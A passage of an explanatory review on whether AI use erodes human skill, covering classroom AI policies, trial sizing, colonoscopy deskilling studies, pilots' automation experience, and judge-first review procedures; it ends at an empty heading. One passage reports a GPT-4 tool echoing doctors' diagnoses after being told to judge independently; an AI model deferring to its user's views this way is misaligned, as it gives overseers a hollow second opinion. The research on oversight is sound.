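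Students pasted 61 percent of their code even when AI was banned, so many of them may have been using it then too, and the ban may have made less difference than the syllabus implied. The share that came from AI is unknown because Fowles and colleagues counted any insertion of more than two characters as a paste, including code that students had copied from elsewhere.

The course also permitted AI, added interviews, and replaced one of its three weekly lectures with interview time, all at once. Students watched recorded lectures at home and did exercises in the two remaining classes. The interviews or the supervised exercises might have offset a loss from AI, or there might have been no loss. To isolate the effect of the interviews, the instructor would have needed another section that permitted AI and used the same lectures and exercises but held no interviews.

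The interviews may still be useful, because 90 percent of the students who answered a survey said the interviews motivated them to understand their code. Students also did not spend less time on assignments, unlike in the Chinese schools where students finished homework faster after taking up AI. But explaining an existing program in an interview does not require students to work out how to write one, as an unaided first attempt does. The exams asked multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions about programming concepts and short pieces of code, so they did not test whether students could write a whole program alone. Interviews also take a lot of staff time, 24 hours per assignment for 96 students at 15 minutes each.

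The randomised study in Carnegie Mellon's proof course has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues gave students the attempt-first feedback tool and the chatbot together, so their comparison cannot show whether requiring an attempt made a difference.

### What a proper trial would take

No published study appears to have randomly assigned some students to write AI-free drafts in class for a term and then compared their unaided performance with that of students who did not. Researchers could run one, but it would have to be much larger than a typical classroom study.

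Suppose a trial has one group write four supervised drafts without AI. The comparison group should spend the same class time on the same topics and get the same comments from the teacher, but have AI available from the start. If the comparison group had ordinary lectures instead, the trial would test the combined effect of writing practice, feedback and working without AI. A school deciding whether to adopt AI-free drafts might care most about that combined effect, but the result would not show whether excluding AI mattered.

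Both groups would follow the same AI rules at home. At the beginning and end of the term, all students would complete a new task without AI, and markers would score it without knowing which group each student was in. A longer unaided paper could show whether practice on short drafts helps with longer work, and a test several months later could show whether any benefit lasts.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable target, since the experiments that steered students away from copying AI answers found several benefits of about that size. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80 percent power, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If they assign students individually, the standard formula gives:

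students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

students per group = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, small effects require much larger groups. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take four times as many students, or 1,568 per group.

In practice, the researchers would probably have to assign whole classes, because a teacher can't easily run both kinds of session in one room. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to resemble each other, and each additional student provides less new information. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.05, which is only an assumption here, classes of 30 require this adjustment:

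multiplier = 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

students per group = 392 × 2.45 = about 960, or 32 classes

The whole trial would need 64 classes and about 1,920 students. The number of classes depends heavily on the assumed correlation: about 17 per group would be enough at 0.01, but 51 per group would be needed at 0.10. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from past exam scores before they start. Adding a few classes would also be sensible, since some students will drop out or miss the final test.

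The number of classes in a study matters more than the number of students in each class. Thomas and Huntley had one cohort in each condition. Even with 500 students in each, any difference could still have come from the reading session that one cohort attended first.

The test at the beginning of the term could make the trial smaller by letting researchers account for existing differences. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, an earlier test and other information, mostly about the students' backgrounds, explained about 38 percent of the variation in final scores. If researchers could explain as much here, both within and between classes, they would need about 20 classes per group instead of 32. It would also help if each teacher taught one class of each kind, so that a good teacher would not give either group an advantage.

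Even 40 classes would be too many for most individual courses, but a large university's first-year writing programme, or several universities together, could run a study that size. The researchers would also need to record how much students used AI at home. If AI-free drafts made no difference, the researchers could use those records to check whether students had ignored their drafts and let AI write their homework, or had used AI too little for it to do much harm to their unaided work.

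## Do the classroom findings carry over to skilled workers?

The main argument for bringing AI-free sessions into workplaces is that skilled workers, like students, lose practice when AI does a task for them. This happens both to a student who has a chatbot write an essay and to a doctor who lets software search for polyps. If practice builds the student's skill and maintains the doctor's, losing that practice should harm both, and regular periods without AI should help both.

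Bainbridge (1983) made this argument long before chatbots, in a paper on the "ironies of automation". The paper considered operators who monitor an automated plant and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Experienced operators could move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring for a long time "may now be an inexperienced one". Automation takes away operators' everyday practice, but they still have to handle emergencies, which demand the most skill.

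The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this to people who check a chatbot's answers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". But some of their evidence comes from people writing essays with ChatGPT, so they already assume that such results hold for people at work.

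### What is different at work

| | Student in an AI-free session | Skilled worker who uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| State of the skill | Still forming | Formed, often over many years |
| Feedback | A teacher comments within days | Often late or missing |
| Who pays for slow work | The student, in time | The employer, customers or patients |
| When AI is absent | In every session and most exams | When it fails or someone switches it off |
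| The task | Producing an answer | Often checking one |

Experienced workers have an advantage over students because a skill practised well past basic competence may survive a long period of partial disuse. But students have the advantage in feedback. A programmer may learn of a mistake within minutes, when a test fails, but a doctor who overlooks a growth in a patient's bowel usually gets no sign of it. If the growth turns into cancer years later, another doctor may be the one to find it. Classroom quizzes helped more when students received corrective feedback, so unaided work that nobody comments on may do less for a doctor than a supervised draft does for a student.

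Practising without AI also has more serious drawbacks at work than in class. A student can spend two hours on an essay without holding anyone up, because nobody else needs it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that when an organisation has people do tasks by hand, it gives up the speed, volume and savings it gets from AI. A hospital might also miss disease in patients on days when it turns its AI off.

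The last row of the table may matter most for human oversight, because the classroom experiments tested whether people could produce answers alone, not whether they could catch an AI's mistakes. A lawyer who drafts a contract without AI once a month may stay good at drafting without getting better at noticing a missing clause in a fluent AI draft.

### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

Evidence from workplaces is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. That study concerned colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals often judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

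Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres were in a trial that switched it on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

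The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Their detection rates were:

before AI: 226 ÷ 795 = 28.4 percent

afterwards, with the AI off: 145 ÷ 648 = 22.4 percent

afterwards, with the AI on: 186 ÷ 734 = 25.3 percent

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed the same, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a change.

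Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors moved their eyes a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the software's markers might search less actively without them.

This explanation differs from Bainbridge's. The doctors in Poland had not stopped practising without AI, which was off for 648 (47 percent) of the 1,382 colonoscopies that the study counted after AI was introduced. Using AI about half the time for a few months seems unlikely to have weakened a skill that most of them had exercised for decades. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed the doctors' habits or attention than their underlying ability.

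van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest a more benign change that they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. This would still be a problem whenever the AI was off, but the doctors might be doing other parts of the job better.

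### Why AI may not have caused the fall

The doctors may have had different patients later in the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas on average, so detection should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of all patients had come for a colonoscopy.

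In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have been tired or rushed because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. But the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and at least some of the increase replaced screening examinations that the centres had stopped doing, so the total workload may have grown much less. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

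Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out). If doctors had started to hurry this step, they would have found fewer adenomas.

The days with AI offer a partial check. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. With the same patients and equally careful doctors, one might have expected a rate of about 36 percent on those days. The actual rate was 25.3 percent, lower than before the doctors had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Something may have reduced detection both with and without AI, such as a change in patients or doctors becoming less careful overall. The software may also have been less useful than in the trials, as several studies of everyday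 practice have found.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for five of the doctors, all women, fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the other fourteen fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The five performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the doctors as a whole had been unusually lucky in the months before AI.

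In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call it "hypothesis-generating", which is fair. The study gives hospitals good reason to keep measuring what doctors can do without AI, but not enough reason to conclude that AI has made them worse.

### Two later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

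| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that range, the change would be:

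odds before = 28.3 ÷ 71.7 = 0.395

odds afterwards = 0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300, or about 23 percent

The study therefore can't rule out a fall of about five points, though its best estimate is a fall of about one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors could lose the habit of waiting for the AI's marker once it is permanently gone.

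Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI. It did not improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to using it. People who pay little attention to a tool have no reason to get worse without it, so the study provides little evidence about experts who depend on AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison with Poland. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the same doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that using AI on some days always makes doctors search less carefully on the others. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out,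 the doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

Doctors can have a good detection rate and still miss the most dangerous growths. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients without AI and only 0.7 percent with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that there were only 47 cancers and that most were too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed. Under either explanation, the doctors still found serious disease when they worked without AI.

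The two later studies also lacked random assignment, and they differ from the Polish one in their software, patients and measures. They are still some evidence against a rapid, general loss of skill among experienced doctors. None of the three studies followed experts who used AI every day for years and then had to work without it.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how prolonged use of automation was affecting pilots' manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, then by hand, and also by hand using only basic instrument readings. For each condition, the researchers recorded how often pilots strayed significantly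 from the correct speed, altitude or course.

The pilots' manual skills held up better than their cognitive skills. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they had lost some proficiency in cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, while other skills remained relatively intact. According to NASA slides on the research, well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but the ability to recall procedures and reason through steps does not. Prophet had found much the same in 1976 among pilots returning from a break, whose cognitive skills declined significantly within a few months.

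Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, guiding the aircraft down towards the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

This seems to conflict with the finding that hand-eye skills last. But a precision approach requires fine control, and Bainbridge thought the refinements of a physical skill were especially likely to fade. A pilot may never lose the ability to land an aircraft but still need recent practice to land it smoothly.

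Haslbeck and Hoermann's work does not establish that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, although Budzyń and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. Pilots with more recent practice may also fly different routes or aircraft, or may choose to fly by hand because they are good at it. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence from aviation or medicine isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided performance.

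Wider research on skill decay supports the distinction between kinds of skill. Gan and Gan summarise a review by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which found that people lose unused cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than unused physical ones. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020) found that retention in safety-critical professions depends on initial training, practice or refresher courses, and task complexity.

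These findings are worrying for people who oversee AI, because their work is almost entirely cognitive. A reviewer of AI-written code has to remember how the system fits together and reason through what each change will do, which is closer to navigating without a map than to holding an aircraft steady. But research on skill decay usually concerns skills people have stopped using altogether. A programmer who reviews AI code all day still reads code and thinks about how it could fail, so they may lose the ability to write a program from scratch much faster than the ability to see what is wrong with one.

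### Experts who are learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a library, a package of reusable code. Gan and Gan cite the study as experimental evidence that AI assistance can affect this learning, with results that depended on how people used the AI, as in the classroom experiments.

These programmers fall between students and experts because they could already read and write code but had to learn how this library worked. The important distinction is therefore between forming a particular skill and keeping one, and the same person can do both in one afternoon. A senior engineer may not be at risk of forgetting how to debug a familiar system, but may learn very little about a new one if AI writes all the code for it.

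Mitchell and colleagues report that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI when working slightly outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. AI makes such work much easier to take on, so more experts may do it. They may also be harder to protect than students, because nobody thinks of them as beginners and their general experience can make them overestimate their ability to judge the result.

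The classroom findings are directly relevant to these workers. A company that wants its engineers to understand a new system could have them first build a small part of it without AI, or let them ask AI for explanations but not for finished code. However, Shen and Tamkin studied what people learn, so their work cannot show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

### Junior staff who never acquire the skill

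In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways AI could harm medical skills. Deskilling is losing an ability through disuse, never-skilling is failing to acquire it, and mis-skilling is acquiring a flawed version that looks like the real thing. In their example, a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) had a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it.

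An employer that solves deskilling may still face never-skilling. A refresher course can restore a skill that a senior doctor has lost, but not one that a junior doctor never learned. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish study won't detect never-skilling either, because the junior doctor had no earlier skill to measure.

The harm may also take much longer to appear. A law firm could give its routine drafting to AI and see no drop in quality for ten years, because partners who learned to draft without AI are checking the results. Quality would start to drop when those partners retired and their successors had never drafted a contract themselves, and by then the firm might have nobody left who could teach them.

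Each employer also has a reason to leave the training to someone else. Routine work is often both the work beginners learn from and the easiest to hand to AI. A firm that keeps giving it to juniors pays for their slower work, and may then lose them to a competitor that didn't train its own juniors this way. A university has less of a conflict because its purpose is to teach students.

But medical training with AI doesn't always have this effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. After at least 500 supervised procedures, each performed 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, and the others in 30.3 percent.

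Each group had only three doctors, so this difference could easily reflect who happened to be in them. The 6,000 patients make the result look more precise than it is. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' detection rates ranged from 22 to 46 percent before they had used AI, so a five-point gap between two groups of three would not be surprising.

The result is still plausible because the software marks a suspicious spot but leaves the trainee to decide whether it is a polyp, with a supervisor there to correct mistakes. The trainee gets immediate feedback on something they might otherwise have missed without knowing it. The software is more like the maths tutor that gave Turkish students hints than the chatbot that gave them answers. A trainee who has AI write an entire diagnosis gets much less practice.

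Levartovsky and Kopylov warn in another letter about the Polish study that trainees could also learn to look for the software's markers instead of polyps. They recommend periodic sessions with the AI off and structured tests of competence. For junior staff, this is close to what teachers already do with AI-free assignments, and for much the same reasons.

### How far the comparison holds

The evidence best supports applying the classroom findings to workers who are still learning. Like students, trainees and experts doing unfamiliar work must choose between having AI do a task and having it explain one, and the strongest classroom experiments are about this choice. AI-free assignments also carry over fairly well, provided the employer can supply a supervisor's time and comments as well as the hours without AI.

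There is good evidence that experts need to use their skills to keep them, particularly for remembering procedures and reasoning through problems. It is much less certain whether ordinary use of AI reduces practice enough to matter, or how long that would take. Pilots have shown weaknesses after years of heavy automation, while the evidence from colonoscopy, over periods ranging from months to three years, is mixed.

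The Polish study gives little reason to think that AI-free sessions would protect experts. Its doctors worked without AI almost half the time, a far larger share than any teacher proposes for a course. Either AI caused their detection to fall despite this unaided work, or something else caused the fall and the study provides no evidence of a loss from AI that needed preventing. Frequent unaided work may help little when nobody tells the doctors what they missed, in which case feedback matters more than additional hours.

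The comparison is weakest for checking AI output. The colonoscopy and flight simulator results show how well doctors find abnormalities and pilots fly on their own. They don't show whether people who keep up their unaided skill are better at noticing when an AI is wrong. Skill probably helps, but a reviewer also has to use it when the AI has already given a plausible answer.

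## Does judging before seeing the AI's answer keep a worker's judgement independent?

The closest workplace counterpart to an unaided first draft is a judge-first procedure, in which people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In an AI-first procedure, they see it from the start.

The few experiments on this suggest that people who judge first follow fewer of the AI's mistakes. But they may also use less of its good advice, so they are often no more accurate overall.

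### What changes in a single case

Suppose a radiologist enters "fracture" for an X-ray and only then sees that the AI answered "no fracture". The disagreement is a reason to look at the X-ray again. If the AI's answer had come first, the radiologist might have glanced at the image, seen nothing to contradict "no fracture", and moved on. Nobody would know that the radiologist would have answered "fracture" without the AI.

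Psychologists use the term anchoring for the pull that an early piece of information has on later judgements. One way to measure it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist thinks that 40 percent of the cells in an image are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 45, the weight given to the AI's advice is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, on a scale from zero (ignoring the advice) to one (adopting it completely). Moving toward advice is often sensible, and going about halfway is reasonable when the adviser is independent and roughly as good as the person being advised.

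Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI made them more accurate overall, but wrong AI advice overturned correct independent judgements at a rate of about 7 percent. The AI's estimates influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and had more influence under time pressure. The experts saw the AI's estimate as soon as they returned to each image, so the experiment shows that AI advice can override independent judgement but does not test whether judging first prevents this.

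A judge-first procedure is meant to protect judgement in the case at hand, which is different from keeping a skill over years. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, make a similar distinction in their theory of how people give up control to AI. Judging first could help with both, since workers practise on every case. But the experiments described here lasted from minutes to weeks, so they couldn't test whether workers keep their unaided skill over years.

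### Automation bias and the limits of training

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

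Experience therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. The drop would probably be smaller in a clinic, where AI makes far fewer mistakes and a radiologist's errors can harm a patient.

In another experiment in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers working alone found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39 percent when they worked with the AI. The group was small, and the test contained unusually many AI errors.

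Telling people about automation bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of research and concluded that the bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is consistent with this. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent for their reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult the AI, according to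 NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it clearly did not make the doctors immune, which is a reason to consider changing the procedure as well as the training.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision to make people reason about it. In an online experiment, they asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

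Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. A comparison group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw its suggestion immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People without AI got 49 percent right on the same meals, so the forcing designs removed only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so judging first may have been no better than a short wait.

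Over all meals, the forcing designs brought no gain. People using them picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply roughly the following success rates when it was right:

forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67 percent

immediate suggestion: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 percent

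The forcing designs seem to have made people doubt good advice as well as bad. People also found these designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do on the meals where the AI was wrong. If an employer chose the most popular design, workers might therefore miss more of the AI's mistakes.

Judging first can also make people use AI more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles with a wrong answer that most people find tempting. People who could answer alone before consulting ChatGPT finally got 67 percent right, compared with 49 percent for those who had ChatGPT immediately and 33 percent for those who never had it. They also sent about twice as many prompts as those who had it immediately, perhaps because they realised they needed help after trying a puzzle alone. ChatGPT's answers were always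 right, so the experiment did not test whether judging first helps people catch mistakes.

### Doctors who answer before or after the AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether it matters if doctors consult AI before or after making their own judgement. They studied 70 US doctors using a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered alone, using ordinary medical references. They then gave their answers to the AI, which compared them with its own, and could revise them after seeing the comparison.

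The judge-first doctors scored 75 percent on average before they saw the AI's answer and 82 percent after. The AI-first doctors averaged 85 percent. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first doctors did about 9 percent better, a statistically significant difference.

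This counts against judging first as a way to improve diagnosis with a very capable AI. It is less informative about oversight, because Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors. The AI scored about 87 percent by itself, so a doctor who deferred to it would usually have done well.

The judge-first group's recorded answers did let the researchers measure how scores changed after the doctors consulted the AI, which an AI-first procedure cannot do. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. A hospital that kept such records could check whether its AI was helping, and in which kinds of cases it was misleading people.

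Seeing the doctor's answer also influenced the AI in the experiment, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's views. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received them, but matched three diagnoses a doctor had given for the same case only 3 percent of the time when it had not received any. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses gives a poor second opinion, so software could have the AI finish its answer before it receives the doctor's.

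### Reading order in radiology

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with each image, and they reported 71 percent of the findings the AI flagged. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, and they reported 65 percent.

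Judging first reduced agreement with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the judge-first radiologists were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the AI-first group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 percent and 96 percent. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the 2-point loss could outweigh the 4-point gain, because the AI was usually right.

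The radiologists who judged first also revised only about 5 percent of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them, although the AI was more accurate overall (94 percent, against their 90). They may have anchored on their own initial answers instead of the AI's.

People do sometimes abandon their first answer for an AI's, especially when they are unsure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36 percent when it was highest. Asking workers to record their confidence along with their answer could therefore help show which disagreements another person should review. Cases where a confident worker still disagrees with a usually reliable AI need review because one of them has made an important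 mistake.

In chest imaging, radiologists can choose between seeing the AI's marks from the start and turning them on after a first reading. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found radiologists worked faster when the marks were visible from the start, with only slightly worse performance. It also describes the evidence as limited and the results as varied.

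Breast screening is an older example of independent judgement. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual practice, in which two radiologists interpret the images independently and an arbitration process settles disagreements. In most judge-first procedures, by contrast, the worker who made the first judgement also decides whether it was wrong.

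### Asking for written reasons

Employers could instead let people see the AI's suggestion first but require a reason for accepting or rejecting it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions, of which four were sound and four were deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions included a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references and an irrelevant data source.

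Students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for students who only had to click accept or reject. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86 percent versus 81 percent), though that difference could be due to chance. Requiring written reasons therefore reduced reliance on bad advice without making students reject good advice. The forcing designs in the meal experiment did not clearly do both.

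The result is encouraging, but half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. Writing reasons also took longer, and being asked for them may have made students suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues could not separate these effects from the effect of having to justify a decision.

Many of the students' reasons were also superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions as "worth adding" or "reasonable", and some gave an identical reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem with it. More often, they rejected it because it contradicted or didn't fit their own argument, so they might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

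The students had drafted their proposals before seeing the suggestions, but they had not judged in advance what needed changing. The experiment is therefore evidence for making people slow down before they accept suggestions, but it does not directly test having them judge first. A procedure that combines the two might have workers record an answer, see the AI's, and then write a reason only when the two answers differ.

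### A hypothetical count of errors

A procedure can catch more AI mistakes and still produce more errors in total. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Workers who judge first catch 35 of the wrong answers, while workers who see the AI's answer first catch 20. The detection rate, or the share of the AI's errors caught, is therefore 70 percent for the first group and 40 percent for the second.

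The judge-first workers also initially disagree with 95 of the 950 correct answers. They do no harm if they reconsider and accept the AI's answer, but each time they stand by their own, they add an error. Assuming that the AI-first workers never reject a correct answer, the totals are:

errors when the AI goes first = 50 − 20 = 30

errors when the worker judges first = (50 − 35) + correct answers rejected = 15 + correct answers rejected

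The judge-first workers make more errors in total if they stand by more than 15 of their 95 mistaken disagreements. To avoid this, they have to give way in at least 84 percent of those disagreements. That means they can wrongly reject at most 15 of the 950 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 percent.

That may be hard to achieve. If they switched to the AI's answer in 82 percent of these disagreements, the rate for people with the lowest confidence in the experiment above, they would keep their own answer in about 17 and make 32 errors in total. If they switched in only 5 percent, as the veterinary radiologists did, they would make about 105 errors. Those rates come from different tasks and include cases where the AI was wrong, so they are only a rough guide.

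The more accurate the AI is, the fewer correct answers workers can reject before they cancel out the benefit of judging first. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the workers' rates stayed the same, judging first would catch 7 mistakes instead of 4. But the workers would also initially disagree with 99 correct answers, and standing by more than three of those disagreements would outweigh the three extra mistakes caught.

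Counting every error equally can also mislead. If missing an AI mistake does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, the judge-first workers in the original example come out ahead as long as they reject fewer than 75 correct answers:

15 × 5 + correct answers rejected < 30 × 5

Following a wrong AI answer could do more harm than rejecting a correct one when the AI misses a cancer, since a false alarm might lead only to another scan. In other jobs, rejecting a correct answer could be just as harmful, such as when a benefits officer overrules a correct decision to pay someone. Employers therefore need to count both how often workers override correct AI answers and how often they follow wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on reliance on AI advice, measures both.

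Sending disagreements to another person, as breast-screening programmes do, could reduce the problem. In this example, that person would have to settle at least 35 + 95 = 130 cases per 1,000 answers, which would take more than four hours at two minutes each.

### Added time

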